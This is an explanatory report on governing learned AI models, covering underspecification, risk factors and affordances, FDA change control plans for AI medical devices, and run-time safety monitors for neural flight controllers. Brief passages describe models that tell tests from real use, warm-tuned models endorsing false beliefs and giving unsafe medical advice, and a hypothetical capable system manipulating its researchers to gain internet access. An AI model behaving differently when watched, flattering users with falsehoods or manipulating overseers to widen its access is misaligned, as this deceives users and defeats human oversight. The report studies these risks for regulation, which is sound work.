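# Governing autonomously learned models: which risk factors to consider and what to require

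## Learned models, risk factors and requirements

An autonomously learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training, on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such models analyse medical scans, steer cars, set prices and trade shares. They also include the large language models behind chatbots and software assistants. Governing them means deciding what their makers and users must show and do before a model is deployed and while it runs. This is difficult because nobody has written down what a learned model will do in every situation, so an inspector has no complete specification to check it against.

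Regulators can instead consider the actions a model is allowed to take, the purpose for which its maker sells it, the conditions in which it runs and how it changes. It is unclear whether limits on a model's actions can make up for not understanding the model itself, and rules written for a product with one stated purpose may not suit a model that serves thousands of purposes.

### From written rules to training

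A payroll program multiplies hours by a wage because a programmer wrote that instruction, so if the result is wrong, someone can find the faulty line in the code. A learned model has no such line because it acquires its behavior through training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the usual method, deep learning. The model is a network of simple units in layers, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between the units. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After enough adjustments, the network can do the task, and what it has learned is spread across its weights, of which the largest models have billions or trillions. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads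 to a particular output.

Training also improves a model only on what the training objective measures. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, while the company that builds it wants accurate and useful answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that these aims only partly overlap. Such a gap is called underspecification, meaning that the designer states a goal or supplies data but does not specify how the system should behave in every situation.

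### What a passed test leaves open

Developers normally test a model on data held back from training. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorise its examples. But the held-back data usually come from the same source as the training data, and many different models can pass the same test.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training process as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training domain. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the team's experiment with fifty image classifiers. All fifty had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order in which the data arrive. They performed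 practically equally on the standard test, but on some tests using images with common defects, such as pixelation and motion blur, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than it had on clean images. A model's relative performance on one kind of defect was also a poor guide to its relative performance on another.

Medical models behaved in the same way. The team built models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The choice of seed affected performance on these pictures more than the standard test suggested it would. Models for skin conditions had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied. A hospital could not have distinguished between such models by their test scores.

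The team deliberately validated these research models only on random held-back data. D'Amour and Heller note that approval of a real medical device involves further checks, including clinical validation. The models were also small by present standards, and greater size seems to solve part of the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models from different seeds and measured how much their next-word probabilities differed, using a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The models first converged sharply, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, faster with greater size, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was least reliable on rare words. Scale therefore helps least on unusual inputs, where assurance is hardest to get by other means, and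 models that agree can still make the same mistake.

Language models carry a further risk because users' requests can leave out necessary details. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions after removing the thing each question referred to. The models asked for clarification only about a third of the time, and among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Running a model several times and looking for disagreement may not be enough to catch such cases. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), answers to programming tasks with missing details varied more on average, but on a large fraction of tasks the models repeatedly settled on a single reading, and nothing in the output showed that the request could be read in other ways.

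Ordinary benchmarks can also miss serious faults. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. This is worse than a gap in coverage, because all testing assumes that behaviour under test is representative of behaviour afterwards.

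As a remedy, D'Amour and Heller propose specifying stress tests for each use, such as tests with an unfamiliar camera or under-represented patients. This is sound advice when somebody knows the use in advance. It helps much less with a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into products that its maker did not choose.

### Locked and adaptive models

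Unlike the models discussed so far, some keep changing after release. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones, which continue to learn after sale. The agency warned that an adaptive algorithm may give a different output for the same input than it gave when regulators first cleared it. In that case, the evidence behind the approval no longer describes the product in use.

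Akin Gump's *to be or not to be that is the question*, a law firm's note on the paper, gives the agency's definition of a locked algorithm as one that returns the same result each time it receives the same input. This definition suits software that reads scans but fits language models poorly, since they usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways. A more useful definition calls a model locked if its learned parameters (the weights and similar numbers) stay fixed until the maker releases a new version, and adaptive if they keep changing in use.

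A system's behaviour can change even when its model's parameters are fixed. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) distinguish the model from the system around it, which includes standing instructions that precede every user's request and databases from which the model can draw text. If someone adds manuals for hacking software to such a database, the system may acquire a skill that the model alone lacked, even though the model's weights are unchanged. They would therefore require a new audit when the database or the instructions change. Makers also update locked models, often by training each version a little further to produce the next, but locking provides a pause between versions for testing.

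### Risk, and the factors that raise it

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Both matter, even when the expected loss is the same. Few people would write the same rules for a machine that loses its owner $4,000 every day and one that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each day of losing $40 million.

A risk factor is a feature of a system or its use that raises the probability or severity of harm but is not itself a harm. For example, a model's access to the internet does not by itself injure anyone, and a model with weak security may run for years without a theft. Risk factors are attractive to regulators because inspectors can often see them before anything has gone wrong. However, a rule based on them will also apply to systems that would never have hurt anyone.

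Which factors matter for learned models? Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without being told concretely how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
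- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses which results to open, reads them, follows up the references and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does all of this itself. The user no longer has to decide which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to do so, along with the chance to notice mistakes at each step.

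Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which in their scheme is closest to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they act only within the factory and affect only the product in front of them. On this account, they are highly autonomous but have no agency. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. Some of the four characteristics are easier to write rules for than others. An inspector can establish whether a person approves each action, but it is much less clear how anyone would measure goal-directedness or where a legal limit on it would lie.

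Sharkey and colleagues make a distinction that is easier to inspect, between a system's capabilities and its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that people or circumstances give it. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current position. For example, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator, so the addition would be a reachable capability.

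The distinction is useful in practice because outsiders can verify a model's affordances more easily than its capabilities. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. Affordances mostly result from people's decisions, such as connecting a browser or issuing a password. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand them. They also raise the main objection to relying on affordances alone. Suppose a very capable system can communicate only with its researchers, through a single terminal. It might use that terminal to manipulate them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be much larger than its contextual ones. Limiting a model's actions therefore requires an assumption about how capable it is, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models improve.

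An early list of factors that developers can adjust appears in an appendix to Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. It has nine variables:

- the scale of use;
- restrictions on high-stakes uses;
- generality, meaning whether one model serves many applications or narrower versions serve each;
- autonomy, including how long a chain of actions the model can take;
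- access to tools, such as web browsing or control of robots;
- how much of the model users can reach or retrain;
- how closely the provider monitors and filters outputs;
- whether the model can plan across many users' conversations at once;
- changes to the model itself, such as releasing a smaller version.

Nearly all of these factors describe the release rather than the model's inner workings, so a developer can change them quickly. Singapore has since published its own factor table for software agents. Shevlane and colleagues, who were writing about disasters on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, thought such adjustments would not always be enough, because even a restricted release could be dangerous if the model was capable enough and had bad enough tendencies. They also observed that a model with dangerous abilities can pose a risk in a seemingly harmless line of business, which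 is a problem for any law that classifies systems by their stated use.

### Where a requirement can fall

A requirement is a condition that someone can check and that a system or its maker must meet, such as "The system shall not send more than a set sum without a signature." "The system shall be safe" is an aspiration, because no one can check it as written. There are five main places to put a requirement for a learned model.

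| Place | What a rule might demand | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Stress tests on conditions missing from the training data | Nobody can list every condition in advance |
| Action interface | A hard limit on sums, speeds or commands | It stops only harms that pass through a controlled action |
| Purpose and operating domain | One stated use, in stated conditions | Users find other uses, and conditions drift |
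| Human approval | A person's consent before any step that is costly to undo | People tire, and the volume may exceed what they can read |
| Later change | A fresh assessment before a new version, tool or data source goes live | Someone must decide which changes count |

The action interface is the set of commands, tools and permissions through which a model's outputs take effect, and the action space is everything that interface allows. The intended purpose, which the EU's AI Act legally defines, is the use the maker states for the system. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which a system may work, such as road type, weather or speed.

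Requirements often fall into two categories at once. Sharkey and colleagues suggest, among other guardrails, that an advanced software agent must get a person's permission before it uses money, runs code, goes online or starts new copies of itself, which is human approval enforced at the interface. Shevlane and colleagues treat wider access to tools as an update that calls for evaluation before launch if it could increase risk, so a change at the interface also counts as a later change.

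Interface rules have the advantage that inspectors can examine ordinary written code. But the rules apply only to one installation of the model. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them from a maker that publishes them, can run the model without those limits. Sharkey and colleagues therefore include security audits alongside their audits of training and deployment.

### An invented example: paying invoices

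In a hypothetical example, a company uses a learned system to pay 10,000 invoices a day. The system got 0.1% of invoices wrong in testing, so the company expects about ten bad payments a day. If the test found ten errors in 10,000 invoices, standard statistical methods would give a range of 0.05% to 0.18% for the true error rate, or roughly five to eighteen errors a day. A larger test would narrow that range.

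A bigger test of the same kind would not show how often the system gets unfamiliar invoices wrong. Suppose the company buys a foreign firm, and 500 of the day's invoices now arrive in a layout absent from the training data. If the system gets a fifth of those wrong, the day's errors rise from ten to about 110. The 0.1% figure is still correct for the invoices on which the company measured it. It is an even poorer guide to errors on forged invoices, because a forger will look for documents on which the system fails.

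Now the company adds a cap of $20,000 a day on total payments to payees it has never paid before. Separate payment software enforces the cap, so the direct loss on new payees cannot exceed $20,000 in a day, whatever the model does. An auditor can confirm this by reading the payment software and trying to break it, without knowing anything about the model. The cap does not change the probability of error, but it limits the severity per day. A fraud that nobody notices for thirty days could cost $600,000, so someone still has to reconcile the accounts.

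The cap does not apply to payments to known payees. The system can still send a longtime supplier $90,000 instead of $9,000, or pay the same bill twice. These errors are less severe than paying a stranger who vanishes, because the money is often recoverable, but recovery takes time and goodwill. The cap's protection also depends on how "new" is defined. If a payee stops being new after one payment, a forger can collect $50 on Monday and send a large bill on Tuesday. If the model can edit supplier records, it can put a stranger's bank account under a familiar name. To close these gaps, the rule would have to treat a changed account as a new payee, keep payees on the new list for some weeks, and prevent the model from altering that list.

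On a busy day, the cap will also delay payments to genuine first-time suppliers until a clerk releases them. Having clerks approve every invoice is impractical. At thirty seconds each, 10,000 invoices take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people, and thirty seconds is barely enough for a review. Approval makes sense for the few payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

All of this works as well as it does because the harm is financial and the money can leave only through payments subject to the cap. If the company also lets the model answer suppliers' emails, a mistaken promise to accept higher prices or a reply containing a rival's confidential terms can cost it more than $20,000, even if no payment reaches the cap.

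## Medical devices that change after approval

Unlike a company that uses a learned system to pay invoices, the maker of a medical device in the United States cannot retrain its model whenever it likes, because the FDA authorises a device as it stood when reviewers examined it. Most devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already lawfully on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest. A clearance letter for an insulin-management program called UpDoc (FDA, 2025) restates the rule that the maker of a 510(k) device must file again for a major change in the intended use, and for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily meet the second condition, since its purpose is to alter the model's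 performance.

The simplest way to comply is to lock the model. But Carvalho (2025) explains in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that a locked model's performance often degrades when it meets conditions unlike its training data, while the new data that could correct it go unused. Filing again is slow, and approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. By the end of 2024, the FDA had granted premarket approval to 1,678 devices of all kinds and received 53,315 supplements for changes to them, or about 32 per device.

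The FDA's solution is to review changes before they happen. In its 2019 discussion paper, the agency suggested that a maker describe in its original application the changes it expected to make and how it would carry them out and test them. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a maker skip a new filing for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The agency issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it with the current version in August 2025.

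### What a plan contains

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. Reviewers examine the plan together with the device.

The description must be specific. Carvalho lists the changes that usually qualify: retraining to improve measured performance, accepting new inputs or working with new equipment, and some changes to the device's use and performance. Every change must aim to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. The maker also states whether a change will be global, the same for all customers, or local, differing between sites.

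The modification protocol has four sections. The data management section describes how the maker will collect and label new data and which data it will use for training, tuning and testing. The retraining section lists the processing steps that may change. The performance evaluation section sets out the tests and the scores a new version must reach. The last section describes how the maker will release the update and inform users.

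Once the required scores are set, reviewers can approve a test for future versions of a model without knowing what those versions will contain. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, compares this to writing software tests before the code, except that here "you're getting your tests pre-approved."

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then the combined effect of all the changes. For example, a new camera and a retrained model may each be harmless alone, but the retrained model may perform poorly on pictures from the new camera. The FDA also recommends that the label mention the plan and that a public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the required performance.

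### What still needs a new submission

A plan covers only the changes listed in it, made in the way it describes. If a maker departs from the plan and the result could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or amounts to a major change in intended use, the maker must file again. According to the UpDoc letter, failing to file would make the product adulterated and misbranded under federal law. Minor changes outside the plan need no filing, but the maker must still review, approve and document them internally.

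A maker that wants to alter the plan itself may also need a new submission. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, reports a further rule for 510(k) devices that limits gradual drift. If a maker updates a device five times under its plan and then files for a sixth change that the plan does not cover, it must compare the new device with the predicate as it stood before any changes under a plan. Otherwise the comparison could miss five small losses, each tolerable on its own. Once the FDA has cleared the updated device in a later submission, however, that version can serve as a predicate, so the reference point can still move, but only after a review.

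The intended use stays fixed throughout. Both the comparison with the predicate in a 510(k) review and the evidence in the plan depend on it. A test on patients with diabetic eye disease shows how well a program finds that disease. To sell the same program for glaucoma, the maker would need to test it on different patients, use different reference diagnoses and reassess how much harm a missed case does. The old plan's thresholds would have no clear meaning for the new use.

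The FDA accepts plans for automatic updates as well as manual ones, provided the maker states which it will use. In the process that Carvalho describes, the maker checks new data for quality, separates it, retrains the model and builds a test set from old and new cases. It releases the model only if the scores meet the criteria in the protocol. Software could carry out all of these steps. A model updated this way is in effect a series of locked versions, each tested before release. The process would not work for a model whose parameters change after every patient, because there would be no finished version to test before the next patient arrived.

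### An invented example: retraining an eye-disease detector

Suppose a maker sells a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan allows retraining on new photographs. The maker may release a retrained version only if its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it flags, is above 85% at the lower 95% confidence limit. Using the limit, rather than the measured figure, allows for luck in the choice of test cases. A common approximation is

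lower limit = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of diseased cases in the test.

Suppose the maker retrains the model and tests it on 100 diseased cases, and it finds 90. The standard error is 0.03, so the lower limit is 0.90 − 0.059, or about 84%, and the version fails. If the model instead finds 900 of 1,000 diseased cases, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the lower limit rises to about 88% and the version passes. At a measured sensitivity of 90%, the maker needs about 140 diseased cases to pass.

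Diseased cases can be hard to find. If one screened patient in twenty has the disease, finding 1,000 cases requires screening about 20,000 patients. This matters most for local updates, because a hospital group with its own version may take years to collect enough cases, and pooling them with other hospitals' cases would defeat the purpose of the local test.

The plan must also name the formula. The multiplier 1.96 is for a two-sided interval; with 1.645, the multiplier for a one-sided limit, the version tested on 100 cases narrowly passes at 85.1%. An exact calculation of the two-sided limit gives about 82%. A maker that could choose its method after seeing the results would therefore have some control over whether a version passed.

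Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries twenty such versions, each on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing one set of cases saves money, but the maker may then select whichever version happens to suit those cases. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or reserve a final test set that the maker uses once.

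Testing sensitivity alone is also not enough. A program that flags every patient has a sensitivity of 100%, so the plan needs a requirement for specificity, the share of healthy patients that the program correctly clears. Among 19,000 healthy patients, a fall in specificity from 90% to 80% would produce 1,900 more false alarms. An update with a sensitivity of 90% would also pass the test even if the version in use had a sensitivity of 94%, which is a reason to require a comparison with the current version.

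Finally, an average can hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 diseased cases come from a new type of camera, and the program finds only 70 of them. If it finds 830 of the other 900, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. D'Amour and Heller's retinal models had the same problem. A plan can address this by setting a separate threshold for each type of camera, but this only covers the types listed in the plan.

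### Why so few makers have plans

Few makers have used this option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter that Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues published in *JAMA Health Forum* in May 2026. Using FDA databases, they identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, the first dating from the third quarter of 2023.

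The team then checked which parts of the plans were public. Public records included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four elements were public for 72%, or about 31 devices. The confidential plans for the other dozen devices may have included the missing elements, but a hospital buying one of those devices could not see in full how it might change.

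Dabek's team considered the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found the process generally accessible to makers with differing levels of experience and attributed the low numbers to as yet unidentified barriers.

Timing partly explains the low use of these plans. The statute was new when the study period began, and the final guidance came out only a year before it ended. Carvalho counts 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, makers obtained about 28 more in 2025, so use is growing from a very low base. But newness does not fully explain the low use, because Carvalho also counts 53 devices of all kinds with plans by the end of 2024, which means more than two-thirds of the early plans were for devices without AI.

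Another likely reason is that a plan saves work only when a change is important enough to require a submission and predictable enough for the maker to write its test in advance. Minor changes don't require a submission, while a new intended use requires one even with a plan. Makers that sell a locked model and expect to replace it with a quite different one may have few changes that meet both conditions.

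The review process also gives a maker in a hurry a reason to go without a plan. Al-Faruque reports that if the FDA and the maker cannot resolve faults in a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. A small company waiting for its first sale might readily do so. Dabek's count of authorised plans cannot show how often this happens, because it does not distinguish makers that withdrew a plan from those that never wrote one. Makers may also avoid plans because they do not want competitors to read a published summary of their future products. Figures on withdrawn plans, which the FDA is well placed to collect, would help to separate these explanations.

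The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a maker specifies in advance, though Carvalho finds it much vaguer about which changes qualify.

### A cleared device that talks to patients

An eye-disease detector has a few possible outputs, while a generative model, which composes text or images, can answer the same patient in countless ways. Nobody can list all those answers in a plan, and a retrained version may differ from the old one in ways that no single score can measure.

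The FDA has moved slowly on generative devices. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed them at its first meeting, in November 2024, and turned to digital mental health devices in November 2025. In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that, according to a government spokesperson, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. A few generative products have a "breakthrough" designation, which does not authorise their sale. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes one of these products, a chest X-ray model.

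UpDoc's clearance complicates the spokesperson's account. In June 2026 the company announced that it had clearance for what it called the first software device with patient-facing large language models, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods. But the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, which concerns a clearance of December 2025, mentions voice and text entry and a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The public record does not show whether reviewers examined one.

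The product's limits on the conversation are clearer. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the target glucose levels. The patient, an adult with type 2 diabetes, reports readings, meals and symptoms by speaking, typing or connecting a meter. The program then calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings, within a limit on how much the dose can change at once. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's protocol does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The consultancy Innolitics concludes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the device is probably a conversational layer around a fixed dosing core.

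The change control plan protects that core. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists five: default values and clinical definitions, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. Each update must pass all of its automated tests. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose, and core clinical decisions must not change. This last condition appears to conflict with some of the permitted changes, such as a higher maximum configurable dose and support for counting carbohydrates at meals. The published summary does not explain how to distinguish a new dosing feature from a change to clinical decisions.

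UpDoc is good evidence that limits on actions can control much of the risk when the model itself is hard to assess. Even if a language model runs the conversation, it cannot invent a dose, but it can pass on a wrong number. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the program records 150, the calculator will produce the correct dose for the wrong reading. The limit on dose changes makes such a mistake less severe but no less likely. The FDA's summary describes usability studies in which patients and doctors completed critical tasks safely, but it gives no error rate for speech and lists no clinical study.

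### Testing devices whose outputs nobody can list

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on more open-ended products. The agency stresses on the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether its ideas would require new legal powers. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

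Innolitics describes the paper in detail, though the consultancy sells help with FDA submissions and had lobbied for some of the ideas. The agency would rate each function on two scales: how independently it acts, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on adjusting insulin would rank high even if the device only provides information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting stroke treatment. A maker could not lower a function's rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction.

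The agency would then test the finished device much as medical boards test doctors, who also qualify without facing every possible case. It proposes ten areas for testing, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, admitting uncertainty, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. Too much caution would also count as a failure, so a device that sent every patient to an emergency department would not pass. Where these tests were not enough, the maker would add clinical evidence, ranging from a review of past cases to a full prospective study.

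The comparison with doctors has a weakness. Examiners know from long experience what else a doctor who passes a medical exam can do. They have much less experience with language models, which may answer hard questions correctly and fail on an easy one that no examiner thought to ask. Lenz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*, which is that the FDA does not explain how makers should derive the criteria for passing when outputs vary and the device may keep changing. Everyone could agree on what 85% sensitivity meant in the eye-disease example, but there is no such obvious measure of a good conversation about chest pain. Without one, a change control plan has no clear test for an update to pass.

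The FDA has not settled on one approach to changes made after approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note, describes options from internal records to authorisation before release, with change control plans as one possible mechanism. A changed device might undergo the same tests as before its first sale.

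Many of these devices will run on a model from another company, which can update it without the device maker's involvement. The maker cannot list a change it does not know about. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and in 2024 it suggested repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced ones. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially describe their training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. It concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information, so a contract with the device maker seems the more dependable safeguard.

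The paper's most consequential question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this exchange because a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring follows the product in use. That is true, but monitoring finds rare errors slowly, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 10,000 conversations and clinicians review 1,000 conversations a month, they will find one about every ten months on average. Monitoring is therefore better suited to frequent or reversible errors than to rare, severe ones. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has allowed for such exchanges in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

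Most of this oversight does not apply to products without a stated medical purpose. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive, says that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many companies keeping to administrative work. The agency does not oversee general chatbots, although people consult them about their health. At the 2025 advisory meeting, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. The same model could give the same advice in a reviewed device and in an unreviewed chatbot, and the legal difference would be mainly the purpose for which each company sold its product.

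## Neural networks that fly aircraft under a safety monitor

UpDoc's dosing rules limit what a patient can receive, whatever software handles the conversation. Aerospace engineers have developed the same arrangement much further, because a neural network flying an aircraft can issue many commands a second and nobody can review each one. In run-time assurance, a simpler program checks the network in flight and takes over when necessary. Engineers concentrate their proofs and tests on that simpler program. European regulators are also developing an approach that requires evidence about the network itself, its training data and the conditions in which it will fly.

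### Why ordinary certification does not fit

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers write down what a program must do, write code to do it, and test the code against those requirements. They must be able to trace each requirement to code and each piece of code to a requirement, which exposes missing functions and functions that nobody asked for. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts this sequence of documents and approvals with machine learning, in which developers repeatedly change the data, retrain and test.

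Tracing the code of a trained network reveals little. The code is short and mostly multiplies and adds, so a few tests can run every line. Those tests show that the arithmetic works, but not that the weights satisfy any particular requirement. In *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, acknowledges that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover systems based on machine learning.

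Flight testing alone cannot show that the most serious failures are rare enough. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means about one failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through flight testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years, and the manufacturer would have to start again after retraining the network.

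### One control cycle

ASTM, an international standards organisation, describes an alternative in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard uses the term "complex function" for the network, or any other component without the usual evidence. Components that do have that evidence surround the complex function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

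For a delivery drone flying towards a wall, one cycle would run as follows:

1. Sensors measure the drone's position and speed. The input manager checks the readings for validity and consistency, so it would reject a position that had jumped 200 metres in a tenth of a second.
2. The network processes its own inputs, such as camera images, and outputs a command.
3. The safety monitor compares the drone's state, the network's behaviour or both with a trigger threshold. Designers set this threshold inside the true safety limit, to leave room for a recovery.
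4. The switch passes on exactly one command, either the network's or the recovery function's.
5. The drone responds, and the cycle repeats. Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the network.

Under the standard, crossing the true safety limit counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if a bad command from the network led to it. This puts responsibility on components that engineers can examine. Updating the network is also easier, because the evidence for the monitor does not depend on how the network works. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not verify the safety mechanism again when the primary controller changes. Makers of medical devices, by contrast, must test every retrained version against an agreed plan.

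Safety monitors can also protect aircraft flown by people. In one of the best-known successes, in May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to calculate where the aircraft was heading and how sharply it could climb, but it did not have to determine why the pilot had stopped responding.

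### The mathematics of staying safe

Hobbs and colleagues represent an aircraft by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and write each safety rule as an inequality. For instance, if a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, the separation in metres minus 30 must be at least zero.

A system can obey the rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. Engineers therefore look for a smaller "safe set" of states from which the available controls can keep the rule satisfied from then on. They describe this set with a safety function h(x), which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. The set depends on the controls as well as the rule, so a car with weaker brakes has fewer safe states.

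The recovery can be an abrupt switch to a backup controller, an arrangement known as the simplex architecture. A gentler alternative is a filter that changes the network's command as little as possible:

choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_network‖², subject to h(x) staying at or above zero

Here u_network is the network's command, and the double bars denote the distance between the two commands. The filter is limited to commands the aircraft can physically carry out. If the network's command is already permissible, the distance is zero and the command passes through unchanged.

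The filter also needs a rule for acting before h reaches zero. A common one, from the theory of control barrier functions, is

dh/dt ≥ −k × h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

### Braking in front of a wall

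A vehicle travelling at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 400/10, or 40 metres. If d is the distance to the wall, the safety function is

h = d − v²/2a

The distance shrinks at rate v, while braking at rate u reduces the speed. Together these give dh/dt = v(u/a − 1). Putting this into the control barrier rule gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

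u ≥ a(1 − k × h/v)

With k set to 1 per second, a vehicle at 20 m/s may coast when it is 60 metres from the wall, because h is 20 and the required braking is zero. At 50 metres, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the network commands 1 m/s² there, the filter raises it to 2.5, but it leaves a command of 4 unchanged. At 40 metres, the vehicle must brake fully.

A simple switch would let the network do anything until the vehicle was 40 metres away, then brake fully. But real systems take time to respond. If 0.1 seconds pass before the brakes act, the vehicle travels another 2 metres, so the trigger must move to 42 metres:

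trigger distance = v × delay + v²/2a = 2 + 40 = 42 metres

Even this assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay. If the network commands an acceleration of 5 m/s² for that tenth of a second, the vehicle reaches 20.5 m/s and needs about 44 metres in all. A designer who knows nothing about the network must plan for the worst command the vehicle can execute.

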